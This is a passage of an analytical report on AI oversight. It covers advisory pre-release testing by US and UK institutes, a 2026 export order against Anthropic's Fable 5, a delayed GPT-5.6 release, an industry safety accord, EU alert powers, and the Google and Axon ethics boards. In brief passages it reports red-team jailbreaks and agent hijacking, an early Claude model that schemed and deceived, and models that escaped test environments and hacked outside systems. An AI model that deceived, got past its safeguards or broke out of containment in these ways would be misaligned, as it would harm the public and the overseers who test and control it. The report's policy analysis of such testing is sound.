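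Kupor and other officials also expect companies to police themselves, with outside audits and direct reports to their boards. They think securities law would make these arrangements about as strong as ordinary government oversight. They reason that directors who have read a damaging audit can no longer plead ignorance, and a company that hides the audit from investors may face a fraud case. Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, knows this field well. But securities law protects investors, so it gives directors much less reason to worry about a model failure that would mostly harm people who own no stake in the lab.

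Critics can answer that a body with such divided leaders will produce little, whatever the merits of its approach. Curi herself thinks competing camps would probably fight over any new rules. Each recommendation has to get past members who disagree, and the losing side can appeal to Trump. Proposals that neither side minds much, such as another study or a new channel for sharing information, are the most likely to survive. Kupor has suggested the task force may recommend dividing AI regulation among agencies. This could be sensible, since bank supervisors know more about banks than a general AI regulator would, and it would also let the members avoid settling their disagreement.

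Disagreement among advisers can help a President who wants to make decisions himself. Neustadt admired Franklin Roosevelt for giving rivals overlapping jobs, because their quarrels brought him decisions that a united staff might have settled without him. Trump has given the task force general instructions. In Kupor's account, nothing may hold up innovation, and the country must stay ahead while it finds a safe way forward. These goals conflict as soon as someone proposes to delay a model by two weeks for testing. One camp would call the delay a bottleneck and the other would call it part of finding a safe way forward, so Trump would still have to choose.

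The first meeting, with a study and no discussion of new rules, is weak evidence for the critics' view, because even a united and determined task force might begin by asking for the facts. If the members agree on a plan, several of them can carry out their share in their own agencies, an advantage Gebbie never had.

### The White House after Wiles

Trump replaced Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller as chief of staff three weeks after the task force adopted its charter. The White House announced the change on November 6 in *President Trump Names Stephen Miller as 33rd White House Chief of Staff* (2026). *Stephen Miller replaces Susie Wiles as Trump's White House chief of staff* (Kim, 2026) reports that it followed heavy Republican losses in the midterm elections and describes Miller as a key architect of Trump's immigration policies and one of his closest advisers. Wiles was moving into a political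 role, according to *Trump names Stephen Miller as White House chief of staff* (Abdalla, 2026), so she may still be able to talk to Trump about AI.

Cairncross's departure became public on November 19. He and Clayton were supposed to run the working group on the AI accord. Isenstadt and Curi reported that he was leaving on friendly terms because he did not want to serve another two years. But Matishak (2026) wrote in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* that Miller had reportedly pushed for the departure and argued that Cairncross lacked the credentials. Both accounts could be partly true, since officials often describe a forced exit politely. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting national cyber director. Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, had already left in June and joined OpenAI in October, which took more technical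 knowledge out of the White House.

After these changes, The Information described a "void" in AI and cyber policy that the White House was trying to fill. The top roles are formally filled, since Clayton chairs the task force and its reports now go to Miller instead of Wiles. It is less clear who, if anyone, has taken over the daily work of getting departments to cooperate on AI. Clayton is the obvious candidate, and in October Gold found that he had received mostly positive reviews in Washington. But those reviews came only days after the first meeting, when there were few results to judge, so they mostly concerned his ability and reputation.

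Clayton had led the task force for a month when Wiles left, so her departure should have left little gap if he had already taken over her work. The reported gap therefore suggests that departments had kept bringing their AI business to the chief of staff despite having a formal coordinator. But part of the gap may have been in cyber policy, where Cairncross and Lind had also left.

Wiles's departure did not change the legal arrangements. The charter, its February deadline and the contract clause in NSPM-11 all remain, and the FTC can still sue. But the White House lost a chief of staff who had chosen to spend time on AI. Much of her influence probably came from her post, which Miller now holds. He can demand answers from the same departments, and if Matishak's account is right, within two weeks he had already helped remove one of the main officials involved. Sacks's influence seems to have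 been more personal, since it outlasted his title by at least six months.

The task force's report, due in February, may show how much depended on Wiles. If Bessent's side wins a real concession without her, such as a firm duty to report incidents, the role depended less on her personally than it seemed. A late or empty report would be harder to interpret, because the midterm defeat and a series of technology outages, including a nationwide halt to flights, have also demanded the White House's attention since the task force began its work.

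## Can reviewers without legal power delay or change a model's release?

Reviewers who cannot stop a release have found flaws that AI companies then fixed, which is fairly good evidence that advice alone can change a model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI also delayed a model's public release by about two weeks because the US government asked it to. This is weaker evidence of what advice alone can do, because the Commerce Department, which ran the review, had just used a binding order against one of OpenAI's rivals.

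### How a voluntary review works

Pre-release review is outside testing of an AI model before the public can use it. In the United States it is mainly the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Neither CAISI nor Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the government's science and technology department, licenses models.

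The American and British institutes both depend on the companies' consent for access to their models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the American institute test their major new models before and after release, and by October 2026 the reviews had also covered top models from Google, according to Curi. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, several leading labs promised the British institute early access, but Politico reported the following April that most of them had not yet provided it.

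The testers look at what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. To test its abilities, they might ask it to break into a practice network or help plan the production of a dangerous virus. To test its safeguards, they look for jailbreaks, which they find much faster if the company gives them more access than ordinary customers get, such as a version of the model that never refuses. No law sets how much time they get for testing.

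Test results go to the company, which usually decides what to put in its own safety report, though the institutes publish some findings themselves. The company also decides whether to release the model. The British institute has said that it is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe. A tester who wants early access to the next model also has some reason to be tactful about the current one.

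### What the June order asks for

Accounts of Donald Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 differ on how voluntary the review is. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but stressed the institutions it creates, including a government-managed review window. Another firm, Steptoe, told clients that developers faced no immediate mandatory barrier. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, put "voluntary" in quotation marks and reported that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing.

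In section 3(c) of the White House order, Trump stated that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are advanced enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Officials then design a framework through which developers "would be able to" ask whether a model they are building is covered. Developers could also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners.

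The 30 days therefore end when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a lab plans to give a group of banks access on October 31, the government could start testing as early as October 1. The order sets no date for the public release and does not specify what happens if the government dislikes what it finds.

The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at biology would not be a covered model. It also gives the main technical decision to the NSA. It does not name CAISI, and the Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the head of NIST.

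Section 3(c) is also narrower than it looks. It stops officials from treating that section of the order as permission to create a license, but not from using powers Congress has already given them. Section 5 expressly preserves those powers, and Commerce used one of them ten days later.

### Flaws found and fixed in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic both described their work with the two institutes in September 2025. OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and does tasks for its user. CAISI's testers combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, and about half the time this let them take control of the computer it was using. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. British testers sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of the reports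 also led to fixes.

Anthropic similarly reported that government testers had found several ways past the filters meant to stop its models from helping with weapons, including hidden instructions and text in cipher. It said one attack worked so broadly that the company restructured its safeguards instead of fixing the individual flaw.

The companies are the main source for these accounts, and they benefit from showing that they listen, although admitting that outsiders broke their safeguards is not purely flattering. Both companies would surely have fixed the same flaws if their own staff had found them, so the reviewers constrained them only if nobody else would have found the flaws in time. That seems likely for an attack that took skilled specialists to put together. But a one-day fix is easy to agree to, and none of these findings is known to have delayed a release.

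Apollo Research, a private testing group in London, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published this advice in its safety report in May 2025, when it released a later version that it said had largely overcome the problem. Anthropic was still training the model when Apollo tested it, so it had probably never meant to release the early version. Apollo's warning may have made the later training more urgent, but the report doesn't show how the schedule would have differed without it.

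### Fable 5 goes out and comes back

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The US government, the British institute and several private groups had tested the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total in the weeks before, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of hacking tasks.

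On launch day, however, Xander Davies, the British institute's head of safeguard testing, wrote that his team had made "substantial progress" toward one (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Within hours of getting access, the team had a jailbreak that produced harmful answers to single questions. After two more days of work, the jailbreak sometimes also let the model carry out several steps of an attack.

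Davies's account and Anthropic's can both be true, because testers can make progress toward a universal jailbreak without finding one. The concern comes from the reviewer, and the reassurance comes from the company. Anthropic released the model anyway, arguing that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer, and that it had made attacks narrow or expensive and would watch for those that succeeded. There is no public sign that the British institute asked it to wait.

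Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone.

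The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get Fable 5 to find software flaws by asking it to read code and fix whatever was wrong. The company said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

SiliconANGLE reported that the British findings were believed to have prompted the order. If so, an adviser in London supplied the facts that an agency in Washington acted on. But other accounts trace the order to researchers at Amazon, and the technique Anthropic described does not sound much like the one Davies described.

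The administration may instead have wanted to punish Anthropic, a possibility that *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* (Combs, 2026) raised within days. In February the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk" (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). But officials soon asked OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with them, to limit a model with similar abilities. This suggests that the worry about hacking was real, though they had given Anthropic an order rather than a request.

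Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards against the technique. The letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, ended the license requirement for exports of both models, "including deemed export". Fable 5 came back online the next day, 19 days after it went offline. Bove (2026) called this a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

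In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report them, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future ones, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Commerce kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. No statute requires Anthropic to submit its next model for review, but since that letter, it could lose the right to sell its existing models if it refuses.

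Voluntary testing lasted weeks but did not stop the release of Fable 5, which a letter with legal force later took off the market in one evening. The testers may still have made the model safer. Anthropic reported the hours they spent but did not list what it changed because of their work.

### GPT-5.6 and the thirteen days

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, but did not open the model to the public that day. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities beforehand. "At their request", it was starting with a small group of trusted partners and had told the government who they were. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that there were 20 partners. According to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, OpenAI's chief executive,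 Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

The review went through CAISI. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part, and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The public got the model on July 9, which was 13 days after the announcement. Quartz (2026) wrote that the administration had "approved" the broad release, although no law required OpenAI to get approval and Trump's order had disclaimed any preclearance requirement.

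OpenAI is the main source here, but it is fairly credible on the delay because it complained about it. It wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps good tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. If OpenAI had wanted to go slowly, it would have had little reason to blame the government. The same announcement also gives OpenAI's own reason for a phased release, that tests could not capture every way people might misuse such a capable model, so it might have begun with a preview anyway. But its objection suggests that without the government's involvement, the preview would have been shorter or open to more customers.

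The review's effect on the model is less clear. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not specify them. Before the talks ended, the company had used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on automated attacks against its own safeguards, and it had planned to keep testing during the preview. Some of the changes would have come from that testing. Comparing the safeguards on June 26 and July 9 could help separate the review's effects from those of OpenAI's own testing, if OpenAI or CAISI published enough detail.

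The GPT-5.6 delay comes close to supporting Neustadt's view over the threat view, but the people who asked for it did have legal power, though not over releases as such. Two weeks earlier, Lutnick's department had shown that it could shut down a leading model without warning, and OpenAI knew this without being told. OpenAI wrote that it had agreed because a short preview was "the strongest path to broader availability". A company would say this whether it had been persuaded or was afraid of getting the same letter as Anthropic.

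The British institute is a cleaner test because it has no comparable leverage over an American lab. Its testers have got companies to fix safeguards, but there is no public case of them getting a company to postpone a launch.

### The accord of September 29

By the fall, several labs had admitted that their models had got out of test environments or into other organizations' systems. Trump responded with a short document that he and the leaders of six companies signed at the White House on September 29. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for OpenAI, as Altman was giving the keynote at its developer conference that day. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

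Its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which quotes much of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and the company must make sure that its models do not hack into systems.
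2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but a company that does nothing faces no penalty. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though the signers accept that it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law.

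None of the four layers lets the government see a model before release or gives the auditor a say in whether it is released. The auditor checks only whether the company's controls "are operating as intended". If a company's control against hacking is to check one conversation in every thousand, an auditor who confirms that it does so can give it a clean report, even if the control misses nearly every attack. Financial auditors work in a similar way, but they have accounting standards that define how books should be kept. AI companies have not yet written equivalent standards, and under the accord they would write them together.

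The second layer depends on managers listening to their own staff. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The outside auditor and the board committee would be most useful in that situation, because they would give the warning two more ways to reach the directors.

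### Would the audits make directors liable?

Kupor and other officials expect securities law to give the audits and board reports real force. Two bodies of law support different parts of this argument.

An investor who sues a company for securities fraud generally has to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement, that the statement mattered to people buying the stock, and that the investor lost money because of it. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the main antifraud rule over a fact the company left out, unless the omission makes something the company did say misleading. A lab that receives a terrible audit and says nothing about its audits may therefore be fairly safe, but it risks a fraud suit if it tells investors that its safeguards passed an independent audit when they failed.

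The accord makes this kind of case slightly easier because each company has now said publicly that it will have an auditor and a board committee. But companies can protect themselves by disclosing risks in general terms. Basu reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the leaked prospectus for its stock market listing. An investor who had read that warning would struggle to claim later that the company had not disclosed the danger.

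The second body of law covers the duty directors owe their company. In Delaware, shareholders can sue directors who made no good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about serious risks, or who had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. These cases are hard to win, but courts have let some proceed. In 2015 the ice cream maker Blue Bell sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had seen bad test results, but the board had no committee or regular process for food safety and never discussed the results. Delaware's Supreme Court let the shareholders' suit go ahead in 2019. Boeing's directors later faced a similar suit over two crashes of the 737 MAX. It settled for $237.5 million, paid by the directors' insurers.

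Blue Bell's directors got into legal trouble because they had no committee of the kind the accord calls for. The fourth layer protects directors from that sort of lawsuit, because a board that sets up the committee can show that it tried. But if the committee receives a report that a model's controls have failed and lets the release go ahead, the report becomes the shareholders' best evidence in a different sort of lawsuit. Officials are right that a written audit can make ignoring a problem riskier for directors, but that risk also gives a company a reason to choose a lenient auditor, or to have its lawyers commission the audit so that it stays confidential.

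Even a strong shareholder lawsuit comes too late to delay a release, because shareholders sue after the harm has happened and the stock has fallen. The money goes to them or to the company. A regulator can act on the risk of harm alone. Boeing had shareholders, a board and lawyers before the 737 MAX crashes, but aviation regulators around the world grounded the plane.

### Why companies take part

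Good testers are useful even to a company that cares only about its own products. CAISI and the British institute can draw on people who know how foreign intelligence services break into networks, and the June order offers developers some of the results of the NSA's classified tests. Labs cannot buy this expertise or these results elsewhere. That is probably enough to explain why companies let the testers in and fixed what they found in 2025, but not why a company would wait two weeks.

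Sales give labs another reason to take part. The order directs officials to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access covered frontier models where appropriate, and it lets developers work with the government to choose early partners. Joining the program may help a lab reach customers who trust the government's judgment. A lab that refuses has to consider how officials will treat it as a supplier, particularly given the contract clause in NSPM-11.

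Reputation matters more after a run of bad incidents. Huang said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned". That is easy to say beside a President, but it also makes commercial sense for a company that wants banks to rely on its products. A government review lets a lab say that someone outside the company has examined its model.

People often add that companies volunteer to head off a law. The accord's mention of future legislation fits this explanation, though it may apply more to companies that want no law at all than to Anthropic. Trump's adviser David Sacks greeted the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", which suggests he may have thought no law was needed. Amodei also signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start". Anthropic's statement protesting the export order had said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments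 through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Fear of legislation is therefore unlikely to be why Anthropic cooperates, unless it fears a badly written law.

Competition works against all these reasons. A lab that waits two weeks for a review gives any rival that doesn't wait a two-week advantage. The reviews known by October covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If Meta or xAI could release an equally capable model without one, those three would have good reason to reconsider. A government that can take a model off the market can make a lab that skips review worse off than one that waits, but a purely advisory reviewer depends on every lab continuing to agree.

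### The European Union's advisers and their alerts

The European Union has dealt with the problem by having its advisers work with a regulator that has enforcement powers. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The panel cannot give companies orders, but it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable, EU-wide risk, or that a model is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules and the company has not been treating it that way.

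Suppose the panel's experts find that a chatbot already on sale in Europe gives novices usable help with a pathogen. They send the AI Office an alert, which has to describe the facts and give reasons. After informing a board of the member states, the Commission can then demand documents from the company and test the model. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, and it can restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could use these powers from August 2, 2026.

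The Act does not require the Commission to act on the panel's alerts. It also gives the panel no right to test a model before release, so its alerts apply mainly to models that people already use. CAISI and the British institute are better placed, since they often see a model weeks before release, but they get only what the company agrees to give them. The panel, however, can ask the Commission to demand information from a company when the panel needs it for its work.

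An alert also puts pressure on the officials who receive it, because the AI Office will have to explain itself if it ignores a reasoned warning and the harm then occurs. When Davies published his team's findings on Fable 5, nobody in Britain or the United States had a legal duty to read them. If Washington did act on them, it was by luck, and Anthropic could fairly complain that it had no published test to meet and no procedure for responding. Under the European Act, a company at least knows who can issue an alert, on what grounds, and what the Commission may do about it.

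## What happened when companies set up AI ethics boards?

A company's own ethics board is easier to ignore than the European scientific panel, because the company writes the board's rules, chooses its members and can close it. Google closed one in 2019 before it formally met. Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras to police, kept a board for four years and took some of its advice. In 2022 the company announced an armed drone over the board's objections, and nine of the twelve members resigned within days.

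### Google's council of 2019

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), Kent Walker, the company's head of global affairs, presented the council as an addition to Google's internal process for applying its AI principles. The eight members included William Burns, a former deputy secretary of state; Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company; and Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher. *Professor Floridi appointed to Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council* (Exeter College, Oxford, 2019) listed face recognition and fairness in machine learning among the subjects they would consider.

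Google's council was to meet four times in 2019, starting in April, with a summary report due by December (VentureBeat, *Google gathers an external panel to consider AI challenges*, 2019). In the council's founding document, Google (2019) asked the members for "a diverse set of perspectives to inform our work". They could not stop a product, and with only four meetings they would probably have discussed general questions rather than particular releases.

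Most of the protest concerned one member, Kay Coles James, then president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group. Critics pointed to her statements on transgender people and immigration. By April 1 almost a thousand Google employees, academics and other people in the technology industry had signed a letter against the council's membership, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, had already turned down his seat. The signers thought that someone who opposed legal protections for transgender people should not advise on whether AI treats them fairly. Google could have answered that diverse perspectives must include conservative ones.

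On April 4 Google ended the council, explaining in a note added to its announcement that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment". TechRadar's *Google dissolves AI ethics council* reported that the council lasted ten days.

The council gave no advice, so its case does not show whether Google would have followed any. Google dropped the council nine days after announcing it, which shows how quickly a company can close such a body. The letter's signers had no formal role, but there is a good case that they constrained Google. Many of them worked there, and Google needs its engineers. In 2018, it had decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone video after its staff protested.

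### How Axon's board worked

Axon also had trouble with membership when it formed its AI ethics board in 2018. It invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups, but most declined. Some disliked the confidentiality agreements that members had to sign. That April, a coalition of 42 groups wrote to the new board, urging it to rule out real-time face recognition on body cameras and to include people from heavily policed neighborhoods. But these critics were outsiders, and the board went ahead.

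The Axon AI Ethics Board's job was to advise the company, "not to formally approve particular products", according to its *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Axon paid each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two full meetings, though some members gave the meeting fee away or refused it. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, regularly attended. Engineers answered written questions, and the members reported that Axon had always given them the information they asked for.

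Axon also made the board six promises, known as its operating principles. The most important was that, for any new technology with substantial ethical risks, Axon would let the board discuss the pros and cons while the company was still considering the idea, and would consult the board before launching a product.

### The advice on face recognition

The board's first report, in June 2019, dealt mainly with face recognition. Members had considered three fairly sympathetic uses: identifying a driver who had forgotten a license, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a local most-wanted list. Each was more complicated than it looked. For example, most open arrest warrants in the United States are for minor offenses, so police could easily use a tool meant for catching violent fugitives to find people with old traffic tickets.

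Axon's AI ethics board concluded that face recognition made too many errors on body cameras and performed worse on women, young people and people of color. It asked Axon to commit not to develop face matching, which compares a face with a database. It supported software that only detects faces, because police can use that to blur bystanders before releasing a video.

Axon agreed not to sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time". The digital rights group EFF, which had a staff member on the board, quoted that phrase.

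The board's advice probably changed little in 2019. Smith had said in August 2018 that the technology was not yet accurate enough, according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product, and a body camera's battery could not have supported continuous face scanning through a whole shift. But the company was interested in the technology. Biometric Update's *Axon says facial biometric software for police body and vehicle cameras* described three patent filings, and Smith later wrote that police agencies wanted the feature. The board seems to have turned Axon's temporary reluctance into a public promise with published reasons, which people could later hold the company to.

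Members claimed other successes in the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), published by the Policing Project, the New York University center that had provided the board's staff. They wrote that the board had influenced Axon's decision to withdraw a new tool for collecting data from social media. They also credited it with persuading the company to promote laws on license plate readers and set up a coalition of community leaders. The withdrawal is the best evidence that the board constrained Axon, since the company had apparently already built the tool, but the members were describing their own influence.

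### A vote against armed drones

In 2021 Axon told its AI ethics board about Project ION, a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun instead. With a drone, they could bring the Taser close while staying back.

Axon's ethics board spent more than a year considering an armed drone for police. It designed a pilot program with the strictest safeguards it could devise, then voted on whether Axon should run it. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) lists the conditions. A supervisor would have to unlock the weapon before each use, a human would have to make every decision to fire, and a legislature would have to authorize the program. Axon would also need to be able to disable the drone if a police force misused it.

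In May 2022 Axon's AI ethics board voted eight to four against the Taser-drone pilot, even assuming the company would meet every condition. WIRED's *Axon's Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board Resignations* reported that a majority had also opposed the idea the year before, but the former members' report records only the 2022 vote.

The four in favor pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year, and thought the safeguards were good enough for a trial in a few cities. The majority accepted that the drone might save lives but doubted that the safeguards would hold in real police departments. The country's 18,000 or so police agencies vary widely in quality. Courts often shield officers from lawsuits, and officers fired by one force may find work at another.

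Research on ordinary Tasers partly supported the majority. One study of Chicago's police found that officers used force 10% more often after getting Tasers and did not use their guns less. However, they used force less often after Axon changed its training materials.

The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, which is partly why they had been so specific about the controls. They were starting to write a public report, which Axon had agreed to.

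### Two days' notice

On May 24, 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A week later an Axon employee emailed Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the board, to say that the company was going to develop Taser drones after all and would propose them as an answer to school shootings. The board had about 48 hours to respond, according to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022). The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) quotes Friedman as saying he "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board.

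Smith announced the plan on June 2. Axon's press release did mention the board's opposition, but about 1,200 words down.

The board had never evaluated drones in schools. Its members doubted the drones would work, since mass shooters often wear body armor, which can defeat a Taser. Axon later suggested cutting openings in school doors so the drones could get through. The plan also relied on live camera surveillance, which the board had warned against for years.

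Smith replied that he had gone public to broaden the discussion, and Police Magazine quoted him calling the school drone "an idea, not a product". Axon had promised to discuss even technologies it was only considering, and two days' warning of an announcement hardly counts as a discussion. Its other promise, to consult the board before launching a product, might not have applied to an idea. The operating principles set no penalty for breaking a promise, so the members could only object publicly or leave.

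Axon paused the project on Sunday, June 5. Nine members published their resignation letter the next day, writing that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". Three former police leaders were among those who did not sign. The board disbanded soon afterward.

The former members later wrote that Axon had paused the project in light of their resignations. The dates fit this account if the members told Axon they were resigning before they published the letter. But Axon had also faced three days of public criticism by then, so the resignations may have been only part of the reason.

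### Whether the gains lasted

Axon was still promoting armed drones at its own conference in January 2023, according to the Policing Project. That July it bought Sky-Hero, which makes drones for the military. DroneLife (2025) reported that by April 2025 Axon was bringing Sky-Hero's small indoor drones to American police so that SWAT teams could look inside a building before entering.

There is no public sign that Axon has resumed the Taser drone for schools, and a 2026 EFF post described the project as paused after a national backlash. The same post reported that another company, Campus Guardian Angel, planned to pilot its drones in Georgia and Florida schools in fall 2026. These drones can crash into an attacker or shoot irritants. Axon's board had feared that competitors with weaker safeguards would follow Axon into this market. Instead, a competitor went ahead with its drones while Axon's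 project was paused, and no advice to Axon could have prevented that.

The promise on face recognition lasted about six and a half years. On December 2, 2025, *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith, 2025) announced a trial with the police in Edmonton, Canada. The trial began the next day with up to 50 officers, and Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) called the force the first in the world to test Axon's version. The cameras looked for 6,341 people on one list and 724 people with serious warrants on another, according to the news site Police1. Trained staff reviewed any matches separately, and officers on patrol did not learn of them.

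The office of Alberta's privacy commissioner warned that it had not approved the Edmonton police's facial recognition trial. The police had sent the commissioner an assessment of the privacy risks that same week. They argued that the rules required them to submit one but not to wait for a reply, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The city's police commission had reviewed the project in September without objecting.

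The 2019 report had set conditions for reopening the question, and Axon probably did not meet them. The board wanted much greater accuracy and equal performance across races, sexes and other groups. Smith wrote that the technology had become "significantly more accurate" but gave no error rates, overall or by group. The board also wanted evidence of benefits and an open democratic process. Smith cited police leaders who called the technology a "game-changer" and polls showing public support.

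Friedman told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Daily Herald, that police should not use such tools without "some clear indication of the benefits". Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, said the program was probably the riskiest of its kind she had seen in Canada, according to Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026). Axon can fairly answer that the only way to learn how the cameras perform on real streets is to try them there, and that it was running a study and had not put a product on sale.

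The design still follows some of the old board's advice. Smith promised to discard the faces of people who do not resemble anyone on the list. Axon also sets the software to miss some wanted people to avoid misidentifying innocent ones. The board had leaned toward both choices in 2019. But each police force draws up its own list, and the board had worried that police would extend the technology to new uses.

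Axon now has an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council instead of the board. Smith wrote that the company was proceeding "with insights from" this council, but he did not say what it had advised or whether any member had disagreed. The old board had published its reasons at length, so outsiders could judge both its advice and Axon's response.

Axon has moved further from the old board's advice on live surveillance. In 2026 it unveiled Axon Vision, which analyzes live camera feeds to spot incidents, according to *Axon Introduces Three New AI Tools During Opening of Axon Week 2026* (2026). Face recognition has not spread to all its products, though. *Charley Moore* (2026), Stanford Law School's summary of a talk by an Axon product manager, says the company's Fusus camera platform did not have it that February.

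### Advice, reports and resignation

Axon's board could help most before the company committed to a product. Its members wrote in 2019 that they needed to see ideas at the earliest stage, because changing a design later could cost too much. But the confidentiality agreements covered products that Axon never produced, so the public might never hear of an idea if the board talked the company out of it early enough.

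A public report makes advice harder to forget. Anyone can compare the Edmonton trial with the conditions the board wrote in 2019, even though the board no longer exists. Reports can also reach people the company does not control. The board's second report, on license plate readers, called for regulation of the whole industry, according to The ALI Adviser's *As Axon Eyes Entry into ALPR Market*. But reports take time to write, and Axon announced its drone before the board could finish one. The announcement also let the former members publish their reasons in 2023, because their agreements did not stop them from discussing what Axon had already made public.

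Resignations from an ethics board hurt a company because they show customers, staff and journalists that people who have seen its plans no longer trust it. A board can usually resign only once. Members who leave can't see the company's next plan or resign over it, and the company can replace them with people who are less likely to quit. Members can threaten to resign more than once, but a company soon stops believing those who threaten and then stay. They could spread out the effect by leaving one at a time, but a company can explain away a single departure more easily.

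So members who are thinking of resigning over one decision have to consider the later decisions they might change by staying. Nine members of Axon's board seem to have concluded that they had little influence left to lose. Danielle Citron, a law professor on the board, told Protocol just before she resigned that Axon had listened in the past, "and maybe not so much anymore". The drawback of resigning became clearer in 2025, when Axon returned to face recognition, the subject on which the board had once been most successful, and Friedman could criticize the trial only from outside.

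### Are ethics boards cover?

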